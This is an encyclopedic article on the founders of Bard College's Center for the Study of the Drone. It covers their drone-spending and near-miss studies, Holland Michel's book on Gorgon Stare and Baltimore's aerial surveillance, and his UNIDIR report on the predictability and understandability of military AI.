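# Surveillance and military AI in the later work of the founders of Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone

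## The drone center and what its founders did next

The Center for the Study of the Drone was a research institute at Bard College in Annandale-on-Hudson, New York. From 2012 to 2020 its staff collected and published information about military and civilian drones for policymakers and the public. Two students, Arthur Holland Michel and Dan Gettinger, founded and ran it. Afterwards, Gettinger's work kept its focus on armed drones, which he catalogued in a handbook. Holland Michel's work shifted towards the software that processes data from drones and other sensors. His main works are a 2019 book on Gorgon Stare, a US Air Force system that films a whole town at once, and two reports on military artificial intelligence for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

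### The center and its publications

Both founders were in their final year when they started the center. Gettinger had read Thucydides in a seminar, become curious about how the choice of weapons shapes strategy, and made drones the subject of his final project. Holland Michel, who studied history and writing, proposed the center to him. In autumn 2012 they put together a faculty team and helped design a course. Bard College lists six professors as co-founders: Thomas Keenan, Gregory Moynahan, Roger Berkowitz, Maria Sachiko Cecire, Peter Rosenblum and Keith O'Hara.

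US drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen were then near their peak, and the CIA would not acknowledge them. The founders recalled in Bard College's *Military and Civilian Implications* (2014) that the public debate struck them as misinformed, largely because nobody really knew what a drone was. They defined a drone broadly, as a machine that uses sensors to gather information about its surroundings and then moves itself or acts on those surroundings. This definition covers unmanned submarines as well as aircraft. It also covers machines that respond to their environment without a human controller, so the center's subject included autonomy from the beginning.

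The center's early work was mostly teaching and journalism. The founders and O'Hara, a computer scientist, designed a class that combined programming with readings from the humanities. Bard students debated drones with West Point cadets, and the center sent a weekly roundup of drone news to a growing list of readers. *The Drone Primer*, a 2014 handbook for general readers, drew on the first two years of research to cover the technology, history, law and culture of drones.

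After that, the center's main publications were counts. Gettinger told WAMC, a public radio station in Albany, that he began counting US military spending on drones because he could find no comprehensive and reliable public figure. The Pentagon's summary of major weapons listed $2.6 billion for existing unmanned aircraft in the 2018 budget request. In *Drones in the Defense Budget*, Gettinger (2017) went through the procurement, research and construction budgets line by line and arrived at $6.97 billion. Half of the drone lines in that request were for $10 million or less, so a count based on a few famous aircraft misses them.

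He acknowledged that even the larger figure was a minimum. Classified programs do not appear in public budgets, and some research funds mix drones with unrelated work. A project can also be funded from a general research fund for years and appear only when it gets its own budget line, so part of an apparent rise in spending may reflect a change in accounting. The next edition, *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request* (Gettinger, 2018), put the new request at about $9.39 billion, including funding for 3,447 drones. It also gave the previous year's request as roughly $7.5 billion, half a billion more than his earlier figure for the same year.

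*The Drone Databook* (Gettinger, 2019) extended the counting to the rest of the world. Gettinger spent a year studying official records, photographs, social media posts and satellite images, and profiled 101 countries. He judged that 95 of them had military drones in active use, 58 percent more than a decade before. He confirmed 21,000 aircraft but thought the true number was probably above 30,000, since he had no quantities for China or Iran, which both hold large stocks. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Databook Update* (2020) raised the number of countries to at least 102.

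Holland Michel also surveyed systems for stopping drones. *Counter-Drone Systems* (Holland Michel, 2019) listed 537 products from 277 firms and partnerships in 38 countries, up from 235 products in the first edition 22 months earlier. He compiled the list largely from news stories and marketing material, so it is a better guide to what companies advertised than to what worked. His interviews with soldiers and police suggested that many of the products did not work well.

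The survey also describes concrete versions of several problems that recur in his later writing on military AI. Acoustic detectors compare a sound with a library of known drone sounds, and radio detectors scan only the frequency bands in their own library. New models come out so quickly that no library can be complete. A detector sensitive enough to catch every drone may raise too many false alarms to be usable. If a system identifies a drone at 750 meters and the drone approaches at 15 meters per second, a security team has less than 50 seconds to decide what to do. An official told him that an FBI team at the 2019 Super Bowl was seconds away from acting against a drone that turned out to belong to an authorized film crew.

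The Center for the Study of the Drone stopped active operations in spring 2020, according to its *About* page, and its website remains online as an archive.

### How the center counted: the near-miss study

The study that the founders wrote together shows most clearly what their method could do. In 2014 and 2015, American pilots reported more and more drones near their aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released two batches of these reports, the first after requests from newspapers and the second after an employee leaked several hundred to *The Washington Post*. Officials and journalists spoke of "close calls", but model-aircraft hobbyists called this sensationalism.

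For *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters*, Gettinger and Holland Michel (2015) read all of the more than 1,000 FAA reports and some from the Department of the Interior. They removed duplicates and cases in which the drone had not interfered with any crewed aircraft, such as flights near stadiums. They converted times and corrected errors, such as an incident at Green Airport in Rhode Island (PVD) that a clerk had entered as Plovdiv, Bulgaria (PDV). Where they could, they filled gaps from news stories and a NASA database of confidential safety reports. An intelligence official compared their list with non-public records to check that no significant incident was missing. The final list had 921 incidents between December 2013 and September 2015.

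They then sorted the incidents by severity. A "Close Encounter" had to meet at least one of four conditions:

- the drone came within 500 feet of the aircraft;
- the pilot declared a near midair collision;
- the pilot took evasive action;
- the pilot's wording implied danger, for example "almost hit".

The remaining incidents were "Sightings," in which a drone flew above its legal ceiling, or near an airport or aircraft, with no clear potential for a collision. Under these definitions, 327 incidents (35.5 percent) were Close Encounters and 594 were Sightings.

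The 500-foot threshold comes from the FAA's rule for two crewed aircraft. Gettinger and Holland Michel kept it as a baseline but thought it insufficient, since a drone's operator may be untrained and have a poor view of other traffic. For the remaining cases, they followed the British board that investigates near misses, which weighs all the circumstances. The board once decided that a drone was probably closer than the pilots' estimate of 300 meters because the crew could make out its colors and four rotors. Of the 327 Close Encounters, 241 were based on a reported distance below 500 feet, so the other 86 depended on what the pilot did or on how Gettinger and Holland Michel interpreted the pilot's words.

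A few months earlier, the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main American hobbyists' association, had analyzed the FAA's data and concluded that only 3.5 percent of the reports were real close calls, as AVweb's *Drone-Airplane Conflicts Are Rare* reported. Gettinger and Holland Michel used largely the same records, and most of the tenfold difference between the two results comes from the definition of a close call. The Academy counted a report only if it mentioned a near midair collision or an evasive maneuver. Gettinger and Holland Michel found evasive maneuvers in 28 of their 921 incidents, about 3 percent, so the two figures are close on that point.

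Neither definition is obviously right. The Academy had an interest in a low number, and its rule can exclude serious cases. In June 2015, a pilot over Charlottesville, Virginia, reported a drone within 25 feet and said there had been no time to maneuver. The Academy's rule counts this incident only if the report also mentions a near midair collision. The broader definition relies on distances that pilots estimated at high speed in a busy cockpit, and the authors warned readers to treat these as approximate.

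Other gaps are in the records themselves, and sorting cannot fix them. The distance to the nearest airport is missing from 256 reports. Some altitudes were measured from the ground and others from sea level. Drones that nobody noticed went unreported, and a pilot who mistook a bird for a drone could report it in good faith. Most important for estimating risk, the reports don't include a count of drone flights that passed without incident. Reports rose from 10 in May 2014 to 100 in May 2015. An FAA spokesperson attributed the general increase to both more drones and greater awareness among pilots, but the records don't show how much each contributed.

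### Gettinger's handbook of armed drones

As the center was winding down, Gettinger told the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems that armed drones were changing. For years the typical armed drone had been a large aircraft, such as the American Reaper, with sophisticated anti-tank weapons. Now lighter munitions were coming onto the market, making it possible to arm many smaller aircraft. Turkey was already fighting effectively with small and mid-sized models.

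Gettinger developed this into a book, *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles: Current Types, Ordnance and Operations*, which the Austrian aviation publisher Harpia brought out in October 2021. According to the publisher, it profiles every armed drone in service or under development, along with others that militaries might arm later. Gettinger worked from publicly available information, as he had at the center. He divided the drones into reusable aircraft that release weapons, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then explode on a target. A short opening chapter sets out definitions and trends, a very long one goes through manufacturers country by country, and a third covers the wars in which the aircraft have flown.

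The book's counts support what he had told the magazine. Duggan (2023), in *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a review for the *Journal of Strategic Security*, gives the totals as 96 reusable armed drones, 57 loitering munitions and 80 kinds of ordnance. Manufacturers had unveiled nearly three quarters of the 96 drones since 2015. About 25 countries owned such aircraft, most of which came from the United States, Turkey or China. Hobbs, in *Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles*, a review for the Australian Naval Institute, writes that about a third of the entries were in service, a third were in development and a third were still concepts.

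Reviewers liked the book as a reference work. Hobbs praised the list of sources at the end of each entry, which lets readers check the entry or read further. Duggan called the book comprehensive and well organized, but questioned Gettinger's point that armed drones let a state deny responsibility for an attack, arguing that so few non-state groups have them that suspicion must fall on a state anyway. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Holland Michel's counter-drone survey had already described non-state groups carrying out strikes from the air, and when several governments fly the same exported model, it may still be unclear which of them was responsible.

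Reviewers complained about the book's accuracy and how quickly it would become outdated. Hobbs found many misprints, including a serious one in an early paragraph that swaps the definitions of the two kinds of weapon the whole book is based on. The correct definitions follow a few lines later. He also thought the book was expensive given how soon it would be out of date, and noticed that it was already missing a new Turkish drone. Corporal Frisk, a defense blogger who had received a free copy, recommended the book but warned that it gives only basic facts on any single aircraft and little on doctrine. Duggan thought its only weakness was timing. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began four months after publication, so the book could not cover the war that has since shown the most about what drones can do in conventional fighting.

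The handbook is Gettinger's latest known book. An undated biography on the bookseller Abbey's page for *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* describes him as an independent consultant and an analyst at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, an American think tank on air and space power.

### Holland Michel's later posts

Holland Michel published *Eyes in the Sky*, the book on Gorgon Stare, in June 2019, while he was still co-director of the center. By April 2020 he was also a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs in New York. He then worked as a researcher on UNIDIR's security and technology team, where he wrote the 2020 and 2021 reports. His latest known position comes from the Carnegie Council's *Arthur Holland Michel* profile, which is undated but treats his time at UNIDIR as past. It lists him as a former fellow doing research with the International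 Committee of the Red Cross and with Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute.

### Terms for what follows

Readers of his work from 2019 onwards need some technical and legal vocabulary. A machine-learning system is software that gets its behavior from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developers supply training data, such as thousands of aerial photographs with the vehicles marked, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its answers match the markings. The system then applies those numbers to new images, and it tends to do worse the less they resemble the training images.

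An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A Reaper drone whose crew picks the target and fires the missile is remotely controlled, not autonomous. A loitering munition is autonomous only if its software makes the final choice of target.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain from attacks if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions. These duties fall on people and states, so it matters whether a commander can foresee what a weapon will do.

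UNIDIR is an autonomous United Nations institute in Geneva that depends on voluntary contributions. Its researchers provide diplomats with studies and proposals, but their publications do not bind governments.

The Group of Governmental Experts is the forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. It operates under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement.

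## Eyes in the Sky: the book on Gorgon Stare

*Eyes in the Sky* is Holland Michel's history of wide-area motion imagery, which is aerial video that covers a whole town at once and is stored so that an analyst can follow any moving vehicle forwards or backwards in time. The best-known example is Gorgon Stare, which the US Air Force put on its Reaper drones. Holland Michel spent almost four years on the research, much of it interviewing the engineers who built these systems. He follows the technology from a laboratory to Iraq and Afghanistan and then to American cities, and ends with proposals for regulating it.

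### From a film to the battlefield

The idea came from the 1998 thriller *Enemy of the State*, in which the National Security Agency hunts a lawyer with a satellite that can follow him anywhere. As Holland Michel recounted in a 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council, an employee of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory in California, saw the film, went home and left his supervisor a message about a great idea. The laboratory's team had no satellite, so they strapped several digital video cameras together and flew them on a helicopter. They hoped to monitor suspected nuclear sites, but few people in government were interested.

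From 2003, roadside bombs in Iraq became the main threat to American troops, and the CIA asked JASON, a secretive group of civilian scientists who advise the government, to study the problem. The scientists were not convinced by armor or by devices for neutralizing bombs from a distance, so they turned to the networks of people who planted the bombs. At one meeting, a member complained that there was no way to watch a whole city at once. John Marion, a Livermore engineer whom a CIA official had invited, stood up and said he had one. The CIA decided on the spot to back it.

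The Army sent the first system, Constant Hawk, to Iraq on crewed aircraft in 2006, and the Marine Corps followed with Angel Fire. The Air Force began developing Gorgon Stare in 2009 and fielded the first version in March 2011. Meanwhile the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had developed a much larger camera called ARGUS-IS. The Air Force built it into a second version of Gorgon Stare, which entered service in 2014.

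*All Activities Monitored*, Jon Askonas's 2019 review of the book in The New Atlantis, credits Gorgon Stare with helping to turn the tide in Iraq around 2006, but the system was not in the field until five years later. Any such help at that time came from its forerunners.

### How the camera works

An ordinary drone camera shows either a small area sharply or a large area poorly. To get both, engineers need more pixels, and the number is easy to work out:

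pixels needed = area watched ÷ ground area of one pixel

If each pixel covers a square 15 centimeters wide, or 0.0225 square meters, one square kilometer takes about 44 million pixels and 40 square kilometers take about 1.78 billion. That is close to the 1.84 billion pixels in the camera's design. *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, written by the camera's designers before it was finished, describes 368 image sensors of five megapixels each. The small surplus is useful because neighboring sensors must overlap slightly. According to Engadget's *DARPA's 1.8-gigapixel cam touts surveillance from 20,000 feet (video)* (2013), the sensors are identical to those in smartphones of the time.

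Processors on the aircraft even out the brightness of the 368 pictures and use the overlaps to stitch them into one. Software then aligns the combined picture with a map, so a house stays in the same place from frame to frame while the aircraft circles. The system stores the images, and people on the ground choose which parts to view live.

They have to choose because the radio link cannot carry the whole picture. At 12 frames a second, the camera produces about 22 billion pixels a second. Even at one byte per pixel, that is roughly 177 billion bits a second, and the link carries 274 million. The designers therefore planned for at least 65 live video windows of 640 by 480 pixels, which together show about 20 million pixels, or 1 percent of the full image. The system can also send small clips of vehicle-sized moving objects from anywhere in the frame.

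The same arithmetic explains why analysts cannot recognize anyone in the footage. From directly above, an adult takes up perhaps 50 by 30 centimeters, which is about seven pixels, and the head takes up one or two of them. Engadget noted that the footage showed the color of people's clothes but not their facial features. Salon's *A new book reveals just how sophisticated surveillance has become* describes a camera that can spot an object six inches wide from 25,000 feet. This description can mislead, because an object that size (15 centimeters) fills only one pixel, so an analyst could see that something was there but not what it was.

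Wider coverage makes the picture coarser. Silicon Chip's *The Amazing ARGUS-IS Surveillance System* puts the later coverage at about 100 square kilometers. If the same 1.84 billion pixels cover that area, each pixel covers a patch of ground about 23 centimeters wide, and a person takes up about three pixels. That is enough for tracking. Holland Michel told his audience that a dot is all an analyst needs to learn where someone went, and that another camera can then provide a closer view.

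### From one bomb to a network

Suppose a bomb explodes at a road junction. An analyst finds the junction in the stored images and runs them backwards until they show someone planting the bomb. The analyst follows that person's car back to the house it came from, then forwards to wherever it went next. The analyst then looks for other vehicles that visited either place and follows those too.

The search grows quickly. If five vehicles visit each address and each vehicle leads to two new addresses, the original two addresses lead to 20 more after one round and 200 more after the next. The method can expose a hidden organization this way, but it also draws in relatives, customers and taxi drivers, because a visit to a house shows contact with the people there but not the reason for the visit.

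This kind of surveillance also takes a great deal of work. One of Holland Michel's sources joked that "it takes a million people to watch a million people." Lieutenant General Larry James, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence and surveillance, said the service was struggling to handle the amount of data from systems such as Gorgon Stare, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Automated tracking is meant to replace manual clicking. The software finds moving spots in one frame, predicts where each will be in the next and links them into a path. It can fail when a car passes under trees or when two similar cars come close together. Some of these camera systems take only one or two frames a second. At one frame a second, a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour moves 14 meters between images, so the software can easily swap two cars at a busy junction and continue following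 the wrong one.

Analysts can repair some of these breaks with other data, which is called fusion. A license plate reader can find a car again after its track has ended, and a street camera can show the face of a person who appears only as a dot from above. Holland Michel considered this combination more worrying than the aerial camera alone. "In a fully fused city," he writes in a passage that Salon quotes, "there may be nowhere to hide." Fusion can also spread mistakes, since a misread plate attaches one person's name to someone else's journey.

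He was also skeptical of software that looks for suspicious driving. Cars involved in violent crimes often wander or make sudden U-turns beforehand, so developers hoped to flag such driving before a crime occurred. On his way to visit one of these companies, Holland Michel got lost and drove the way its software was meant to catch. In a hypothetical city where 10 of 500,000 daily car trips lead to a violent crime, software that flags 90 percent of those trips and only 1 percent of the others would flag nine dangerous trips and about 5,000 harmless ones.

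### Military claims and test results

Holland Michel told the Carnegie Council that these systems were making a big difference on the battlefield. His main figure was for Blue Devil, four surveillance aircraft in Afghanistan credited with the killing or capture of 1,200 suspected insurgents in three years. This figure is weak evidence for Gorgon Stare, a different system. It also seems to be the number that Salon traces to an engineer's boast online, and it doesn't show how many of the suspects were insurgents.

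Holland Michel acknowledged that he could confirm little. The records are classified, and nobody would tell him how many people the systems had helped to capture or how many soldiers' lives they had saved. The Air Force repeatedly declined to make claims about results. The Kirkus review of *Eyes in the Sky* praises his account of the cameras' bumpy development but notes that he reveals little about their effectiveness in war. Even if attacks declined where the cameras flew, the cameras' contribution would be hard to isolate because American forces were also using phone intercepts, captured documents and interrogations.

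The most detailed official evidence on Gorgon Stare is unfavorable. In January 2011, Major General James Poss told *The Washington Post* that with the new system "we can see everything." About three weeks later, a draft memo leaked from the Air Force's 53rd Wing, which had tested the system in Florida. The testers found it "not operationally effective and not operationally suitable," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *All Eyes on Gorgon Stare*, and opposed fielding it until the Air Force had fixed the problems. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, which attributes the memo to the Pentagon's central testing office, quotes more of its findings. The cameras were only marginally good enough to track vehicles and could not track people. Night images were poor, and gaps where the camera images were stitched together appeared as a large black triangle that moved across the picture.

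General William Fraser, the head of Air Combat Command, replied that the reports were overblown, that fixes were in place and that the system would deploy the following month, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By July 2014 the system had flown 10,000 hours in support of combat operations. Those hours show that commanders had a use for it, but not that the faults were gone or that it caught the right people. The memo is also limited as evidence, because the testers examined the first version, which the Air Force had replaced by early 2015 with an ARGUS-based one that had twice the resolution.

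### Baltimore

Ross McNutt, who had designed Angel Fire, left the military and founded Persistent Surveillance Systems to sell the technology to police. The company flew over Ciudad Juárez in Mexico in 2009. In early 2016 it began flying over Baltimore, recording 32 square miles at a time. The Texas billionaire John Arnold paid for the Baltimore flights, so the police did not have to ask the mayor or the city council for money, and neither knew about the flights at first.

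Holland Michel visited the operations center while the flights were still secret. He sat at the back of a briefing in which an analyst showed detectives how the company had tracked a group of killers from the scene of a shooting. One detective called it the best briefing he had ever seen. Supporters said the flights produced information on 105 crimes. The footage could also help suspects. Officers had justified searching one house by saying that visitors came and went constantly, but the aerial images showed only a couple of people visiting once or twice a week.

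Going outside afterwards disturbed Holland Michel. The plane was too high for him to see, and the people around him probably did not know it existed. The city's rules required police to delete footage within 30 days unless it was connected to an investigation, but a recording of a whole city almost always contains some crime, so police could keep all of it.

The public learned of the flights from news reports that August, and the outcry ended them. The Police Foundation, a research organization, later concluded that the program had not been secret, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *BPD's aerial surveillance program holds potential, needs study*. That conclusion is hard to accept because the police had not told residents or, at first, the city government.

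For the second attempt, in 2020, the police announced the program in advance and invited outside evaluations. Arnold's philanthropic organization, Arnold Ventures, paid for the contract of about $3.7 million. Planes photographed the city once a second during the day from May to October. The contract limited the resolution to one pixel per person. Between 15 and 25 analysts worked only on serious violent crimes and aimed to give detectives a first briefing within 18 hours.

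The measured benefit was small, according to RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021), which gives the results of an early evaluation that Arnold Ventures also funded. The program supplied evidence in only 10 percent of the crimes it was designed for, partly because it started with one plane and never had the planned three. Among cases that police had not solved within a day, those with aerial evidence had a clearance rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. RAND estimated that the program may have helped solve 11 additional crimes, at a cost of about $335,000 each. This estimate is uncertain because the crimes a plane can record happen outdoors in daylight and may differ from others in ways the comparison missed. RAND drew no conclusion about the program's overall effectiveness.

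Police did not always keep to the limits they had announced. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University's law school, audited the trial and found that for the first three months the company had kept all the images, although the police had promised to delete unused ones after 45 days. In one investigation, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked her visitors.

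### The 2021 ruling

Local activists had sued before the planes took off. American law had long treated anything visible from public airspace as open to view. Holland Michel pointed out in *The Atlantic* that this put a phone photo taken from an airliner in the same category as footage from an extremely powerful police camera. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a long record of where someone's phone has been. Holland Michel said in 2019 that the same reasoning could support a challenge to aerial tracking.

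The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). The majority accepted that police may follow a person in public for a short time without a warrant. But a stored record of everyone's movements lets officers go back over weeks and work out a person's habits and relationships. The majority held that using such a record is a search, and that doing so without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment.

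The city had argued that the images showed only anonymous dots and that every track ended at nightfall. The majority answered that most people begin and end the day at home. An analyst can follow a dot from a crime to a house, see who leaves the next morning and check plate readers and street cameras along the way. The judges also cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random location points could single out 95 percent of them. The study is less decisive than the argument about homes, because its records followed each phone for 15 months, while Baltimore's tracks often lasted a few hours or less.

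The vote was 8–7. According to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*, one dissenter called the decision the "most stunning example of judicial overreach" he had seen in 31 years on the court. By then the city had canceled the contract and deleted about 86 percent of the images. The majority objected to the lack of a warrant, so the decision leaves room for police to use such imagery with one.

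### Rules or a ban

In the book and the talk, Holland Michel proposes that operators should tell the public what they are doing, set clear goals and get the community's consent. They should protect the recordings, delete them on schedule and log everyone who views them, so that there is a record if an officer looks up a spouse or a rival. He also proposes that people should be able to see footage of themselves, and that software should have only a limited part in decisions about using force or whether there is enough suspicion to justify a search.

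He preferred such rules to a ban partly because the technology has real benefits. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, one aircraft with an infrared camera could have found the people stranded on rooftops across New Orleans. He also did not think anyone could stop it. "We cannot stop the onset of technology," he told one questioner. "We need to keep up with it." The technology's parts come from phones and game consoles, and a dense network of street cameras with face recognition can track people in much the same way.

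Askonas was less willing to accept this. He argued in his review that technology seems inevitable to most people because a small, largely self-regulating elite makes the decisions about it. Kirkus called the book "mildly alarmist" and said the safeguards would accompany such programs "in a perfect world." *Book Review ‘Eyes In The Sky’*, from the British campaign group Drone Wars, praised the book but said it skimmed over some technical details. It also asked when this kind of surveillance is justified at all in a country with far less gun crime than the United States.

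The technology's history partly supports the critics. Holland Michel observed that every publicly known city program had ended largely because people objected, and wondered whether the public had found a technology that went too far. Baltimore then tried something close to his approach, with public meetings, a deletion schedule and outside auditors, but the police still kept images they had promised to delete. The auditors exposed this, which supports his rules, but lasting limits came only after a change of mayor and a lawsuit. His case against a ban is stronger for the underlying method than for planes over cities, which voters and courts have shown they can stop.

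### Where the technology stands in 2026

It isn't clear whether Gorgon Stare is still flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, a current profile of the drone that carried it, mentions a variety of sensor pods without naming this one. The Air Force has 182 Reapers and plans to keep 140 through 2035, but Houthi forces in Yemen shot down at least seven in 2025, and about a dozen more were lost in combat over Iran. Wide-area imagery requires an aircraft to circle one place for hours. Houston Cantwell, a retired Reaper commander, warns in the magazine's *Air Force Chief* that any aircraft is very vulnerable when it loiters in search of missile launchers. Long circling flights suit wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents had little that could reach a high-flying drone.

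Holland Michel predicted that most major cities in the developed world will "someday" be under wide-area surveillance. No permanent program over an American city appears to have followed Baltimore's, so his prediction has not yet come true. The Fourth Circuit's ruling binds only courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

His technical forecasts have held up better. In 2019 he described cameras shrinking from more than 1,000 pounds to 30, and expected software to take over the tracking. In July 2026 the company Sapient Perception announced plans to put high-resolution sensors and onboard tracking software on high-altitude platforms, as part of an EU-funded project. According to the company's press release, carried by sUAS News as *Sapient Perception Goes Stratospheric* (2026), the software will pick out small objects over large areas in real time without overloading the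 link to the ground. The intended uses include protecting infrastructure and finding ships that hide their positions. The release gives no test results. If an American police force bought such a system to track people, the Fourth Circuit's reasoning would still apply, because the majority considered it irrelevant whether location data came from a phone or an aerial camera.

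## The 2020 report on predictability and understandability in military AI

UNIDIR published Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* on September 22, 2020, while the Group of Governmental Experts was meeting in Geneva. Diplomats widely agreed that autonomous weapons should be predictable and understandable, but it was unclear what either word meant for an intelligent machine, or how anyone would measure or enforce these qualities. Holland Michel wanted to clarify this by "bridging the science with the policy," as he put it in UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020). His report covers military AI in general, though weapons are the hardest case.

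The report's title refers to a "black box", the common name for software whose workings people cannot follow. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a paper on the military use of such software, quotes Holland Michel's description of a black box: "we know the inputs and outputs but can't see the process". He distinguishes predictability, which concerns what a system will do, from understandability, which concerns why it does it. A system can have one without the other. For example, a die is easy to understand but impossible to predict, while a car's brakes are predictable even to a driver who has no idea how they work.

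### Three kinds of predictability

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. A program that finds 95 percent of the trucks in trials is technically predictable if it also finds about 95 percent in the field, but not if it finds only 60 percent on some days, perhaps because the battlefield looks different from the training images.

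Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate a system's individual actions on a mission. An example of the kind Holland Michel uses is a drone that explores a cave on its own. It may steer around walls exactly as it did in testing, so its technical predictability is high. But the soldiers who send it in don't know how the tunnels run or who is inside, so they can't know where it will turn. Any autonomous system involves some of this uncertainty. If the soldiers knew the route in advance, they could program it and would not need an autonomous drone.

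The predictability of effects is how far people can foresee the results of using the system. If the cave drone carries only a camera, it produces a map whichever way it goes, so its unforeseen turns hardly matter. But if it carries an explosive and attacks anyone its software classifies as a fighter, its route determines whom it meets. To foresee who will be killed, the commander then needs both technical predictability, to know that the software will classify people as it did in tests, and operational predictability, to know roughly whom the drone will meet and where it might explode.

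Reliability differs from predictability because it measures how often a system fails, not whether anyone can foresee the failure. Suppose two drones each fail on one mission in 100. Drone A always fails in fog, which occurs on one mission in 100, and never fails otherwise. Drone B fails in ways that nobody can list. A's commander can prevent every failure by canceling the missions with fog. B's commander can't do this, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 missions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If both drones move to a coast with fog on 30 missions in 100, A's failure rate will rise to 30 in 100 if it flies in fog, but nobody can say how often B will fail there.

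*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) draws the same distinction between predictability and reliability, because a failure can be predictable. However, its definition of predictability combines performance relative to training data with whether people can anticipate behavior, two things Holland Michel keeps separate.

Several things raise or lower predictability:

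- **Task.** Shooting down incoming rockets allows fewer surprises than searching a town for fighters.
- **Environment.** Open sea has fewer kinds of object in it than a market street, and an adversary may deliberately change what the sensors pick up.
- **Learning in use.** If a system keeps adjusting itself after testing, the tests describe an earlier version of it.
- **Duration.** The longer a system operates, the more the situation can change from what the commander knew at launch.
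- **Interacting systems.** Two drones form one pair that can affect each other's behavior, 10 drones form 45 pairs and 100 drones form 4,950.

### Understanding depends on the person too

Holland Michel defines understandability as how well a particular person can grasp why a system does what it does, so it depends on both the person and the system. An engineer with a week to study the logs might work out why a drone turned left, but an operator supervising six drones under fire, on a screen that shows only colored boxes, probably could not. Workload, interface, experience and trust all affect understandability. An operator who trusts a system too much stops questioning it, and one who trusts it too little may ignore a correct warning.

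*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) supports this view. It describes systems that are understandable in principle but opaque in practice to users without the skills to question them. Training and better screens can help those users, but they help less when even the developers cannot tell what a neural network's layers represent, or when a system rewrites its own program during a mission so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running.

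### Before, during and after use

The report follows a system through its life, starting before use, when lawyers and engineers have to judge whether a weapon can comply with international humanitarian law. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) drew on the report for this stage in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research. Reviewers have to anticipate how the weapon will perform in its intended tasks and surroundings, and model how it could fail and the effects of each failure. Predictability lets them apply test results to the field. Understandability lets them check whether the software got its answers for good reasons. For example, a program that recognizes tanks by the muddy tracks behind them would pass every test on wet ground, and a reviewer who saw only the scores would approve it, but it would fail in a desert.

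During use, a commander needs to foresee the system's effects well enough to decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Operators also need to understand the system enough to tell a fault from a sensible response. When a drone leaves its planned route, it may be avoiding an obstacle the operator cannot see, or its navigation may have failed. An operator who cannot tell which might abort a good mission or let a dangerous one continue.

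After a system is used, investigators have to find out why it behaved as it did, why its actions had the effects they had, and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects and took steps to avoid undue harm. Understandability matters most at this stage, because if nobody can reconstruct the system's behavior, investigators may be unable to tell a bad order from a software fault. In his 2021 report, Holland Michel discussed responsibility for failures that nobody could have foreseen.

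### What explanations can do

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing people how a system reached an output. According to ORF's *Managing Expectations*, DARPA began a program in 2016 to replace black boxes with "glass box" systems. One common method colors the parts of an image that most influenced the result. If software labels a truck as military and the coloring falls on its canvas cover, an analyst learns that the cover mattered, but not whether a farmer's truck with the same cover would get the same label. Someone has to run the software on such trucks to find out.

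The explanation may also be wrong about the system. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that these methods favor explanations people can read over complete or even realistic accounts of how a network makes its predictions. He thinks this is broadly the right approach. For a weapon it is risky, because a clear but inaccurate explanation could make an operator more confident in a wrong target. The Royal Society's *AI and interpretability policy briefing* notes that, for some applications, developers can instead build a system that people can interpret from the start, sometimes with no loss of accuracy.

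In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argued that explanations mainly help engineers who design an AI system or investigate new and unwanted behavior. He thought soldiers who use the system in combat benefit far more from working with it in a close-knit team until they can reliably predict what it will do and respond accordingly. In Holland Michel's terms, Wood puts predictability ahead of understandability when a system is in use.

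His argument works best where soldiers can see the results of the system's actions. A crew that has watched a ground robot get stuck in mud 20 times knows where not to send it. Software that proposes targets gives its users much less to learn from. If it labels a civilian's house as a command post and a missile destroys the house, the strike can look like a success. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) calls for giving explainability higher priority and cites Israel's use of such a system in Gaza. Experience may only make users more confident when errors stay hidden, so they need a way to check the reasons behind a recommendation.

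### Five proposals and a missing measure

The report ends with five avenues for action, which *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* lists:

1. adopt a common set of terms for predictability and understandability;
2. explore civilian work on both;
3. study what determines the appropriate level of each;
4. develop standard metrics to grade them;
5. assess whether testing and training can give people a robust understanding of AI and prepare them for its unpredictability.

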